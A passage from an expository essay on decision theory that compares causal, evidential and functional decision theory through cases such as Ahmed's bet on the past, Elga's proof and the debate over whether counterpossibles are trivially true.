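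Another defence appeals to self-knowledge. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires fully. If a hidden cause influences her act only through them, the act gives her no further evidence about the cause. This could help in the smoking lesion problem, where the lesion works through a love of smoking. It doesn't help Eve, because a cosmic ray bypasses her beliefs and desires. The better she knows that her reasoning favours the $1, the more clearly taking the $100 would indicate a ray.

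Evaluating decisions instead of bodily movements seems to be the evidentialist's best reply, since Mullen argues on other grounds that options are typically decisions. If a ray can strike only after Eve has decided, deciding to take the $100 is no evidence of a ray. The risk is one in a million either way, so deciding on the $100 is worth almost exactly $100 and deciding on the $1 almost exactly $1. Even a credence of one in a trillion that she will decide on the $100 is enough for her to choose it.

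It still leaves a gap, because a ray might interfere with the decision itself. Mullen considers a similar case in which a hiker fears that a supernatural being will strike her down just before she decides to ford a creek. Appealing to an earlier mental act, such as willing to ford it, doesn't help, because the being could strike before that too. And if Eve is certain how her reasoning will end, *q* is zero and she is dividing by zero again. A designer could force her to try each action occasionally, but a forced trial would bypass her reasoning, as a ray would.

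### Devices that defy predictions

Determinism might seem to make this kind of certainty available to any agent. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore predict the whole future. Such a being could presumably tell an agent what it was about to choose. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, explains why determinism guarantees no such thing. Her central example is a device that does the opposite of whatever someone predicts it will do. A contrary route program would need only three lines:

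```
1  read prediction
2  if prediction == "north": return "south"
3  return "north"
```

This program is as deterministic as the original one. An onlooker who sees the input can easily predict what the program will return, as long as she keeps her forecast to herself. But any forecast entered at line 1 will be wrong, no matter how skilled the forecaster is.

Ismael resolves the puzzle partly by pointing out that the laws of physics determine the future only in combination with the total state of the universe, which no predictor inside it can fully know. In Newtonian physics, however many past events a predictor lists, there could be another body whose gravity would change the result. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so even an event in the very near future can depend on influences that haven't yet reached the predictor.

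The other part of her solution is that a prediction shown to the device becomes one of the causes of what the device does. The predictor would have to predict its own prediction, revise it in light of that, and so on, and more computing power wouldn't help. Ismael contrasts this with Seth Lloyd's argument that, in general, people can't find out what they will decide by any method simpler than simulating the decision. She thinks even an instant simulation wouldn't establish what a person will do, because a person who saw the result could defy it. This lends some support to the claim in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* that a free choice may not always be predictable, even with full information about an agent who doesn't choose at random.

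Some predictions make themselves true. If a machine is asked "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael thinks decisions are like this. Whatever a person decides, she cannot be wrong that she has decided it, so she is free to make the decision whose effects she likes best. Eve is in this position before she settles on the $1, since expecting to decide on the $100 would have been just as self-fulfilling. Ismael roughly advises treating one's decision as a free variable and forming expectations about what one will do only after deciding. Eve instead lets an expectation she already has determine her decision.

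The contrary program shows that some agents cannot learn their choice in advance from a prediction, but many agents aren't contrary. If Tuesday's map came with a note saying that the original route program would return "north", the program would ignore the note and return "north" anyway. Likewise, a driver might hear from a friend who had already run the program that she would take the north road, believe it, and take that road. If she then wanted to check that this was the better choice, she would need to know how long the south road would take, even though she already believed she wouldn't drive on it.

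## When the past and the laws of nature fix the choice

If determinism is true, any possible situation in which the driver goes south has either a different past or a broken law of nature, even if nobody tries to predict her choice.

Gallow brings out the difficulty with four claims that all sound right:

- If the driver had gone south, nothing would have broken the laws of nature.
- If she had gone south, the universe would have started out in the same way.
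- If she had gone south, something that is actually true would have been false.
- If two things would have been true had she gone south, so would anything that follows from them together.

These claims cannot all be true. Under determinism, a universe that started the same way and broke no laws would have had exactly the same history. Accepting that nothing would have been different would not help CDT because, as Gallow points out, every option would then have the same utility, and no choice could be irrational. The usual remedies let either the laws or the past vary.

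### A small miracle or a different past

David Lewis (1979) let the laws vary. On his account, the closest situation in which the driver goes south has the same history as the actual world until shortly before she chooses. Then a "small miracle" occurs, an event that breaks the actual laws just enough to send her south. Perhaps one neuron fires that did not actually fire. After that, everything follows the actual laws again. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes the account as a trade-off between matching the past and obeying the laws, since no situation in which she goes south can do both perfectly.

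The account suits CDT because it keeps the past almost entirely unchanged. When an agent in Newcomb's problem imagines taking both boxes, the miracle in the imagined scenario happens in her brain today, long after the predictor filled box B or left it empty. But the account also implies that if the driver had chosen differently, our best theories of physics would have been false, and Gallow finds that hard to believe about an ordinary choice of road.

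Cian Dorr defended the opposite answer in 2016. He argued that if the driver had gone south, the laws would still have held without exception, but the universe would have been different all the way back to its beginning. The differences might be tiny, such as small shifts in the positions of particles. Gallow objects that this is no easier to believe, because the driver's choice of road doesn't seem to influence the start of the universe.

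For an ordinary journey, it hardly matters which account is right. Neither a stray neuron nor a few displaced particles would change Tuesday's traffic, so the south road takes about 45 minutes on either account. It matters when an agent bets money on facts about the past or the laws of nature.

### Suzie's bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet of this kind. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, he describes a woman called Suzie who is certain that determinism is true. She is about to raise or lower her hand, and either movement commits her to a bet on the same proposition:

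P: The state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand.

By raising her hand, Suzie stakes $1 to win $10. By lowering it, she stakes $10 to win $1.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

Nothing Suzie does now affects what happened in 10 million BC. On Lewis's account, the hypothetical in which she raises her hand and the one in which she lowers it share the same ancient past. They therefore agree about P, because "the actual laws" still refers to our laws when she imagines a world that breaks them. If *p* is her credence in P, a CDT agent in her place calculates:

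EU(raise) = 10*p* − 1(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

EU(lower) = 1*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Raising her hand comes out $9 ahead whatever *p* is, so she raises it.

She then loses a dollar, as she could have known she would. If she raises her hand, the past and the laws did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. Nobody in her position ever wins or loses $10. A bookmaker who kept offering the bet could take a dollar each time from anyone who followed CDT.

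An action can be better in both columns and still be sure to do worse, because each column compares a possible outcome with an impossible one. If P is true, Suzie will lower her hand and win $1, and she could have won the $10 above it only by a miracle. If P is false, she will raise her hand and lose $1, and only a miracle could have cost her $10. Ahmed shows that, given Lewis's hypotheticals, her options amount to bets about the laws of nature. Raising her hand is a ten-to-one bet that something will break those laws within the next five minutes, though she is certain that nothing will.

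Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist isn't entitled to cross out the two impossible payoffs and just compare −$1 with $1. Before Suzie decides, she gives some credence to the possibility that P is true and she lowers her hand. Since she regards P as independent of her choice, she must give just as much credence to the counterfactual "if I raised my hand, P would be true", and CDT weights the $10 by that credence.

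Ahmed's case is closely related to Newcomb's problem. Adding $10 to every payoff can't change which action has the higher expected utility, and it turns the table into this:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $20 | $9 |
| Lower hand | $11 | $0 |

This is Newcomb's problem with $11 in place of the million, $9 in place of the thousand, and a predictor who is never wrong. Ahmed accepts the parallel but thinks his version is more damaging. Many people would take both boxes even against an infallible predictor, whereas everyone he asked about Suzie, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred lowering her hand. The causal decision theorists he asked agreed, and insisted that CDT did not really recommend raising it. This was an informal poll, and some of the difference may come from the minus sign in front of the $1, since people tend to dislike a certain loss. His stronger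 point is that believing you face an infallible predictor is outlandish, while plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

Rejecting determinism doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the laws involve chance, but make it 80% likely that some ancient state Q obtained if Suzie lowers her hand and 80% likely that it didn't if she raises it. Raising pays $3 if Q obtained and costs $1 otherwise, while lowering pays $1 if Q obtained and costs $3 otherwise. Raising is $2 better whether or not Q obtained, so a CDT agent raises her hand. But on average, people who raise their hands lose 20 cents and people who lower them gain 20 cents.

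### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's other case concerns the laws themselves. A scientist has strong evidence for L, a deterministic theory of the fundamental laws, and a colleague asks whether she accepts it. She can assert L or deny it, and she cares only about saying something true. It seems obvious that she should assert L.

In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz (2014) explains why Lewis's counterfactuals give a different answer. If L is true and she asserts it, denying it would have taken a miracle, so L would have been false and her denial true. If L is true and she denies it, asserting it would have taken a miracle, so her assertion would have been false. If L is false, it would normally have been false whatever she said.

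| | Asserting L would be | Denying L would be |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she asserts it | true | true |
| L is true and she denies it | false | false |
| L is false | false | true |

Denying L never does worse than asserting it and sometimes does better. A CDT agent who is 99% confident in L will therefore still deny it, because the remaining 1% is enough to favor denial. Schwarz imagines her explaining this to a puzzled colleague. She says that she does believe L, but that L would have been false if she had asserted it, so she had no choice but to say something false.

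Dorr's counterfactuals avoid this result. If the laws stay fixed, L is as likely to be true in one hypothetical as in the other, so asserting it has a 99% chance of being right. They also imply that if Suzie had raised her hand, the ancient past would have been different and P would have been false, so raising it is worth −$1 and lowering it is worth $1. As *Fixing the Past and the Laws* notes, combining CDT with these counterfactuals therefore produces the advice that Ahmed prefers. But Ahmed thinks the combination no longer deserves to be called causal, because it counts differences in the past that Suzie doesn't cause.

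Dorr's account also fails on a bet in which Kment keeps Suzie's payoffs but changes the proposition to "the laws of nature, together with the state that the world was *actually* in yesterday at noon, determine that she lowers her hand". Even when Suzie imagines a different past, "actually" picks out the real one. Dorr's account also keeps the laws fixed, so the proposition has the same truth value in both hypotheticals. Raising her hand again comes out $9 better, but it again loses $1. So each account of counterfactuals gives bad advice about a bet on whatever it holds fixed.

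### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no account of counterfactuals of the usual kind would let a causal decision theorist handle both of Ahmed's cases. His proof covers every theory that scores an action by its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it, as long as the supposition yields ordinary probabilities and makes the action certain. These theories include standard versions of both CDT and EDT.

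Elga imagines an agent who can raise her hand or lower it. D is the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and she thinks D more likely than not. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She faces two problems with the same beliefs:

- In "Betting on the laws", raising her hand endorses D and lowering it denies D. She cares only about being right.
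- In "Newcomb on the past", she receives a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T if she lowers her hand.

She should surely endorse D when she is betting on the laws. In Newcomb on the past, the reasoning that favours taking two boxes favours lowering her hand, since she can't affect H and lowering always adds T. Elga shows that no theory of this kind can give both answers. With the hooked arrow used as before, endorsing D is the better choice only if

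P(raise ↪ D) > P(lower ↪ not-D)

Lowering her hand in Newcomb on the past has to be better however small T is compared with M. This requires that

P(lower ↪ H) ≥ P(raise ↪ H)

If she raises her hand and D is true, then H must be true, so on that supposition H is at least as probable as D. If she lowers her hand and H is true, then D must be false, so on that supposition not-D is at least as probable as H. Together these give:

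P(lower ↪ not-D) ≥ P(lower ↪ H) ≥ P(raise ↪ H) ≥ P(raise ↪ D) > P(lower ↪ not-D)

The chain says that a number is larger than itself.

EDT agents avoid the problem by raising their hands in Newcomb on the past, just as they take one box in the original problem. Causal decision theorists have to give up something they wanted to keep, and Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, doesn't say what they should give up. Some philosophers question whether the past and the laws are beyond an agent's influence. Ahmed considers a theory on which anything that agents can use as a handle counts as a cause. On this theory, Suzie's choice would affect the ancient past, but every human action would also be a cause of the events that caused it. Ahmed doubts that a theory with this result is about causation at all.

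Elga's Newcomb case and Suzie's bet have the same structure, except that $10 is added to every payoff and raising and lowering swap roles. Anyone who agrees that Elga's agent should lower her hand for every value of M and T should therefore say that Suzie should raise hers. So Elga sees a verdict that Ahmed considers absurd as one of CDT's attractions. A causal decision theorist who thinks that Suzie should lower her hand has to explain what makes her case different from Newcomb's problem.

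### Ignoring what the laws rule out

Sandgren and Williamson try to provide that explanation. They agree that Suzie would have won $10 if P had been true and she had raised her hand, but they deny that this gives her a reason to raise it. She knows that only a violation of the laws could produce that result, so aiming for it would be wishful thinking. In their Selective Causal Decision Theory, an agent excludes any combination of action and state that she knows would break the laws. For each action, she then rescales her credences in the remaining states so that they add up to one, and calculates expected utility as usual.

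When Suzie evaluates raising her hand, she crosses out P, because P would determine that she lowers it. That leaves only the state in which P is false, so raising is worth −$1. When she evaluates lowering her hand, only P is left, so lowering is worth $1 and she lowers it. In Newcomb's problem, a full box does not by itself determine how many boxes she takes, so she crosses out nothing and takes both.

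The theory also works for someone who has doubts about determinism. Suppose Suzie gives 49% credence to being determined to raise her hand, 49% to being determined to lower it, and 2% to nothing having determined what she will do. P is false in that last case, so raising is still worth −$1. For lowering, she crosses out the case in which she is determined to raise her hand and rescales the rest:

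49/51 × $1 + 2/51 × (−$10) ≈ $0.57

She still lowers her hand. If her credence were 10% in the last possibility and 45% in each of the others, lowering her hand would be worth −$1, the same as raising it, and she would be indifferent. Under ordinary CDT, she would raise her hand at any of these credences.

Some causal decision theorists defend CDT by denying that Suzie faces a decision. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that an agent in this sort of case can't consistently regard both actions as open. As Sandgren and Williamson point out, the same argument seems to rule out every choice made by someone who believes in determinism. James Joyce argues more carefully that there is nothing to decide only when the payoffs depend on states that each settle what the agent will do. On his view, the driver still has a choice of roads, but Suzie has no choice between bets.

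Sandgren and Williamson answer Joyce with a case involving three actions and three possible states, where each state rules out a different action. The first action pays $100 in the state that rules it out and nothing in the others. Each of the other actions pays $10 in the two states that allow it. Even Joyce has to count this as a decision, because every state leaves the agent two available actions. Yet if she follows CDT and is confident enough that the first action is ruled out, she will take it, although it can't earn her anything. If she ignores the impossible results, she will take one of the $10 actions instead.

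It is less clear how sure she has to be before crossing out a payoff. If she is only 99% sure that the ancient state would determine her action, she might still count every payoff and raise her hand, or she might treat 99% as sure enough to cross some out and lower it. Sandgren and Williamson describe both policies, and a third that depends on what she knows, but do not choose among them. They did not design the theory to handle bets on the laws by itself, and they set aside laws that only make an action very likely.

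Kment goes further than crossing out payoffs and holds that an agent should evaluate each action on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that her decision doesn't causally affect. He shows that this combines the rival theories. The agent values each action by EDT on the assumption that those facts determine her action and by CDT on the assumption that they don't, then averages the two values, weighted by how likely she thinks each assumption is. Suzie is certain of determinism, so she uses EDT, values raising her hand at −$1 and lowering it at $1, and lowers it.

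Kment's theory needs no special list of forbidden results, but it seems to apply well beyond Suzie's case. A determinist thinks that the past and the laws determine everything she does, so she would apparently always have to follow EDT and take one box in the original Newcomb's problem. Kment acknowledges that he departs from CDT in some versions of that problem, and he rejects the principle that an agent should always prefer an action that does better in every state she can't affect.

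### Beliefs that shift during the decision

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, questions the assumption in Elga's proof that the agent evaluates her actions with the same credences in both problems. Fusco argues that the agent can start with the same credences and end with different ones, because learning what the prizes are can change what she expects to do, and therefore what she thinks a predictor foresaw.

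In her example, a very reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go there. Suppose you begin 75% confident that you will stay, and therefore that the $10 is in Hoboken. If you follow CDT, you value staying at $7.50 (75% of $10) and going at $3.75 (25% of $15). Staying looks better, so you become more confident that you will stay, which makes staying look better still, and you end up in Hoboken. Now suppose the predictor instead put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and you can pick up another $5 by going to Secaucus. Going is $5 better whatever she predicted, so although you begin with the same credences, you become more confident that you will go, and you end up in Secaucus.

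This shows that the same starting beliefs can lead to choices that no single set of final beliefs would support, but it doesn't help Suzie. Let *r* be her credence that she will raise her hand. Since P is true exactly when she lowers it, her credence in P is 1 − *r*. Raising is worth 10 − 11*r* dollars and lowering 1 − 11*r*, so raising stays $9 ahead as her beliefs change. She becomes certain that she will raise her hand and loses $1, believing that lowering it would have cost her $10.

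The bet on the laws is also a problem for Fusco's defence. As long as the hypotheticals keep the past fixed, denying L does at least as well as asserting it in every row of the scientist's table. Changing the scientist's credences only shifts weight between rows, so it can't make asserting L the better choice. Fusco's defence therefore seems to need hypotheticals in which the past varies when the agent bets on the laws but stays fixed in Newcomb on the past. She says her approach doesn't commit her to a claim about whether the past or the laws would have been different. That may be true of her examples about towns, where the money depends on neither, but it is hard to see how she can stay neutral about a bet on the laws.

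### Holding both fixed

People change what they hold fixed from one conversation to the next. Gallow gives the example of someone on a high roof with no safety net below. A bystander says, "If you jumped, you would die." The person on the roof replies that she doesn't want to die, so if she jumped, there would be a net. Both seem right, because he holds fixed that there is no net, while she holds fixed that she wants to live.

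McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, argues that the classic version of CDT takes too little account of how counterfactuals depend on context, and develops a version in which the laws might stay fixed in one decision and the past in another. For Suzie, the context would have to let the ancient past vary, so that raising her hand is worth −$1. In Kment's rewritten bet, it would have to let the laws vary. Elga had considered a theory of this general type, and said the challenge would be to specify how the decision determines what stays fixed, especially when one decision combines both sorts of bet.

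Schwarz describes a decision that involves both the past and the laws of nature. A scientist has strong evidence for L, a proposition about the laws, and for a proposition about the early universe. Together, the two propositions entail that she lowers her hand. Lowering it signals that she accepts both, and raising it signals that at least one is false. Schwarz thinks she should lower it. But there is no possible situation in which she raises her hand and both propositions are true, so on the supposition that she raises it, she is certain to be right, while lowering it carries some risk of being wrong. The result is the same whether the supposition holds the past fixed, holds the laws fixed, or simply adds the news that she raised her hand, as in EDT.

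Schwarz's verdict isn't obviously correct. If we judge Suzie's options by what people who choose them actually receive, we should judge the scientist's the same way, and anyone who raises her hand in this case will have told the truth. To get Schwarz's verdict, we have to imagine her raising her hand while both propositions remain true, which is a contradiction. He suggests this might work if the laws specify what would follow from an intervention on her hand, even one that never happens. Replacing "lower" with "raise" would then produce a false signal. But he worries about how anyone could assign a value to a result that contradicts itself.

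Gallow's theory also holds both the past and the laws fixed. He accepts that if the driver had gone south, nothing would have broken the laws and the universe would have started out the same way. He therefore has to give up the principle that whatever follows from those two claims together would also have been true. His theory works well for two simple bets. In the first, the agent is certain that no miracles ever happen. One option pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one, and the other pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. The second bet has the same payoffs, but they depend on whether the universe began in the state she is certain it began in. If her choice affects neither fact, she compares $10 with $1 in each bet and takes the $10. She would choose wrongly in the first bet on Lewis's account and in the second on Dorr's.

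Holding both the past and the laws fixed is less promising for Suzie. P is about the ancient past and the actual laws, so it would stay fixed, and raising her hand would again seem $9 better. Gallow could perhaps deny that she would win the $10 by raising her hand, since he no longer accepts everything that follows from a set of counterfactuals, but he would need to say what she would receive instead.

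A hypothetical can therefore be free of contradiction and still lead to a bad choice. When Suzie uses Lewis's account to imagine raising her hand, she imagines a coherent world with slightly different laws, and reasoning this way costs her a dollar. The scientist who is asked only about L does better to imagine denying it while the past and the laws stay the same, even though no possible world is like that.

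## Supposing that a function gives a different output

The laws of nature might have been different, so Lewis could describe a possible world in which one extra neuron fires and the driver goes south. But no miracle could make the route program's function return "south" on Tuesday's map, because its output is a matter of arithmetic. FDT nevertheless asks agents to suppose that their own decision function returns something it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition, which they consider FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

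### Two calculators

Two physical systems are subjunctively dependent if their behaviour depends on the same mathematical function. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both add 6288 and 1048, each will show 7336, although neither affects the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast subjunctive dependence with coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. They count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down whatever the Paris calculator displays would have written a different number if the display had been different. But subjunctive dependence doesn't require a shared history. Humans and aliens could discover addition independently, and their calculators would still agree.

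If the Paris calculator had shown 7337, the Tokyo calculator's output would depend on the cause. If a cosmic ray had hit the Paris machine, the Tokyo one would still have shown 7336. If 6288 + 1048 had been 7337, both would have shown 7337. Only the first of these could really happen. CDT's intervention on an action resembles the cosmic ray, because it changes one machine and leaves the other alone, while FDT's intervention resembles the different sum.

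FDT requires supposing a different sum because the predictor in Newcomb's problem is like the second calculator, and her forecast has to change with the agent's action.

In symbols, the rule is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action *a* that maximises E(V | do(F = *a*))

P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. V is the value of the outcome, E(V | …) is its expected value, and "do" marks an intervention. F is a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of FDT(P, G, x), the calculation the agent is carrying out. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this self-reference is harmless because the agent only needs a name for the output and doesn't have to know its value beforehand.

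Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that could handle any mathematical supposition, for example by calculating how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Nobody knows how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has a graph showing what would change along with F. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for graphs that include mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

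### Playing against a copy

The difference between the two interventions is clearest in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one deterministic program. Each copy knows that the other is identical. Without communicating, each must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about its own payoff:

| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

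Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, work through this game. A CDT agent's action has no causal effect on the other copy, so the probability *p* that the other copy cooperates is the same in both of its hypotheticals:

EU(cooperate) = 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*

EU(defect) = 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is. The other copy reasons in the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

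The alternative is to intervene on the algorithm that both copies run. If it returns "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets 2. If it returns "defect", both defect and the agent gets 1. The agent therefore cooperates, purely out of self-interest. (Soares and Fallenstein attribute this reasoning to updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that treats this game in the same way.)

Cooperating can be the better choice even when the opponent is an imperfect copy of the agent. Suppose the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is better whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time. It is harder to say how far the supposed change in output should spread when the opponent's program merely resembles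 the agent's.

A designer can get copies to cooperate without using impossible suppositions. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that CDT agents also cooperate in this sort of game if each cares about the other's payoff as much as its own. Adding the two payoffs makes cooperating worth 3 + *p* and defecting worth 2 + *p*, so cooperating is better whatever the other copy does. But this changes what the agents want, and it leaves open what two selfish copies should do, though Schwarz thinks they should defect.

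### When every counterpossible is true

FDT's comparison of 2 with 1 depends on the claim that if the shared algorithm had returned "defect", the agent would have got 1 rather than 3. But if the algorithm actually returns "cooperate", that claim is a counterpossible, and the standard theory of counterfactuals treats it no differently from the claim that the agent would have got 3.

Lewis and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that a counterfactual is true if its "then" clause holds in the closest possible worlds where its "if" clause holds. When the "if" clause is impossible, there are no such worlds, so nothing can make the counterfactual false. It is trivially true, just as "every unicorn is a fish" is true because there are no unicorns. Vacuism is the view that all counterfactuals with impossible "if" clauses, called counterpossibles, are trivially true.

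Vacuism would ruin FDT if the agent took its hypotheticals from true counterpossibles. Schwarz notes that if FDT had recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, box B would have been empty, but it would also have contained a million dollars and a round square. In the game between copies, the action the algorithm doesn't return would lead to all four payoffs at once. If each payoff gets a probability of 1, that action is worth 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6, while the action the algorithm does return is worth 2 or 1, so the action it doesn't return would always look better.

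People seem able to tell good counterpossibles from bad ones, which may seem a good reason to reject vacuism. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from cryptography. Much of the internet's security relies on the assumption that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check). It seems right that if P equalled NP, this security would fail, and it seems this would still be right after someone proved that P ≠ NP.

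Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, argues that vacuism is nevertheless correct. (He is not the Williamson who proposed Selective Causal Decision Theory with Sandgren.) He shows that vacuism isn't an arbitrary detail of Lewis's theory. Suppose that whether a counterfactual is true depends only on which possible worlds make its "if" clause true, and which of those also make its "then" clause true. All counterpossibles then have the same truth value, because no possible world makes their "if" clauses true. "If A were true, A would be true" is surely true even when A is impossible, so all counterpossibles are true.

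Mathematicians also use counterpossibles in proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that *p* is the largest and consider *p*! + 1, where *p*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *p*. If *p* were the largest prime, this number would be prime, because no prime up to *p* would divide it. But it would also be composite (a product of smaller numbers), because it is larger than *p*. The proof needs both claims, although they contradict each other. Williamson argues that a theory that makes some counterpossibles false is likely to reject steps like these.

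### Why some counterpossibles look false

The best-known objection to vacuism is an example from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible. It seems obvious that if he had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. According to vacuism, however, it is also true that they would have cared.

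Williamson attributes this reaction to a useful but fallible shortcut. To assess a counterfactual, people imagine that its "if" clause is true and ask whether the "then" clause would follow. If they conclude that the children would not have cared, they reject the claim that the children would have cared, and stop there. This works well when the "if" clause is possible, because a possible supposition doesn't lead to contradictory conclusions. But people often do the same with an impossible supposition, without considering whether it is possible.

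Williamson gives a numerical example in which the shortcut fails. If 289 were divisible by 3, would 290 be too? The natural answer is no, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But 288 is divisible by 3, so if 289 were too, their difference, 1, would also be divisible by 3. Adding 1 to 289 would then give another multiple of 3, 290. Both arguments are valid, but the one for "no" is shorter and comes to mind first. He thinks that philosophers who call one impossible situation "closer" than another are often just noticing which conclusion people reach first.

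If he is right, the same could be true of an FDT agent. When she supposes that her function returns "two boxes", she concludes that box B is empty because this follows in one step from the description of the predictor. With enough steps, she could also derive that the box is full. Programs that search for proofs about their own actions can run into contradictions of this kind.

Williamson insists that a trivially true counterpossible can still be informative. Suppose someone who isn't sure whether Plato and Socrates were the same person hears from a trusted friend that if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. He can infer that they could not have been the same person. But this is little help in making a decision, because the agent learns only that an option is impossible, and she needs to know what would happen if she took it.

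### Worlds where mathematics is false

In 1997, Nolan proposed adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. A counterpossible is true if its "then" clause holds in the closest impossible worlds where its "if" clause holds. In the closest worlds where Hobbes secretly squares the circle, the mountains are still far away and the sick children have other worries, so it is false that the children would have cared. FDT could use the same idea. In the closest worlds where the agent's function returns "two boxes", the predictor still has an accurate model of it, so box B is probably empty.

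This gives FDT the intended answers only if those worlds are the closest. One attempt to measure closeness, by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, begins by counting the sentences in each impossible world that conflict with the relevant background facts. Williamson doubts that counting could give a useful measure when each world contains infinitely many sentences.

His other objection concerns names. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, so one can't explode without the other, but an impossible world can contain the sentence "Hesperus explodes" without "Phosphorus explodes". FDT has a similar problem if the agent's copy is written in another programming language. In some impossible worlds, one version of the program cooperates and the other defects, which gives the agent 0 or 3. FDT needs the worlds in which both versions change, so a theory of impossible worlds would have to explain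 why those are closer.

Other philosophers extend causal graphs to facts that could not have been otherwise, which is close to what FDT does. Hicks (2022), in *Counterparts and Counterpossibles; Impossibility without Impossible Worlds*, describes Alastair Wilson's example of Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. In every possible world, either both exist or neither does. Yet Wilson holds that if an intervention had prevented Socrates from existing, the set would not have existed either, but Socrates would still have existed if an intervention had prevented the set from existing. In FDT, changes likewise spread in only one direction, from the function to the physical systems that compute it.

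Hicks prefers an account that avoids impossible worlds by using counterparts. For example, water is made of molecules and could not have been perfectly continuous, but a continuous fluid in another possible world can stand in for it because the two behave alike. He says this approach doesn't obviously extend to mathematics, where FDT would need it.

### A case from computability theory

Matthias Jenny argued in 2018 that mathematics itself depends on some counterpossibles being false. A problem is algorithmically decidable if a single algorithm could answer every instance of it correctly. Three famous problems are not:

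- The halting problem asks whether a given program ever stops.
- The validity problem asks whether a given formula of first-order logic is true on every interpretation.
- The problem of arithmetical truth asks whether a given statement about whole numbers is true.

According to Dohrn's *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, Jenny accepts that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too, but denies that arithmetical truth would be. Jenny uses such judgements to explain reducibility, saying that problem A is reducible to problem B if and only if A would be decidable if B were. If vacuism were true, every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent would be true, so arithmetical truth would be reducible to the validity problem, but mathematicians have shown that it isn't.

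Dohrn, who takes no side on vacuism in general, replies that mathematicians can make these distinctions without any false counterpossibles. A known recipe would turn a complete list of answers to the validity problem into answers to the halting problem, but no recipe would turn the same list into the truths of arithmetic. Neither fact depends on whether an algorithm could produce the list. A mathematician can accept one counterpossible and reject the other by checking for a recipe, and this remains useful even if both are trivially true. In the formal theory, mathematicians similarly describe a computer with an "oracle", a storage device that holds all the answers to one problem, and study what else the computer could work out.

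Dohrn also cites Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne, who complain that none of the counterpossibles Jenny treats as false come from mathematicians' writings. This weakens Jenny's appeal to mathematical practice, although mathematicians might well reject these counterpossibles if asked.

Dohrn's reply suggests a way for a vacuist to use FDT. An agent could look for a recipe that turns her function's answer, whatever it is, into a description of box B, instead of asking what would be true if her function returned "two boxes". In Newcomb's problem, feeding each possible answer into the recipe gives the familiar $990,000 and $11,000 without any false arithmetic. The agent must give up the claim that her hypotheticals are true and their opposites false, but that may not be much of a loss if hypotheticals are only working steps towards a decision.

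The recipe also has to use the function's answer in the right places. In the game between copies, a recipe that uses the answer only for the agent's own move, and treats the other copy's move as a separate unknown, gives 2*p* and 2*p* + 1 again. It has to use the answer for both moves to give 2 and 1. Avoiding counterpossibles doesn't determine which recipe the agent should use.

### Probabilities and contradictions

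FDT also needs probabilities for the outcomes in its hypotheticals, and Schwarz argues that supposing something impossible leaves the agent without proper probabilities. Let H be the false claim that a certain function returns "two boxes", and let P* be the agent's probabilities once she has supposed H. Then:

1. P*(H) = 1, because she is supposing H.
2. P*(the axioms of arithmetic) = 1, because an agent who was no longer sure whether 0 = 1 couldn't calculate anything.
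3. The axioms entail not-H, and whatever follows from something certain must be certain too, so P*(not-H) = 1.
4. But a claim and its negation must have probabilities that add up to one, so P*(not-H) = 1 − P*(H) = 0.

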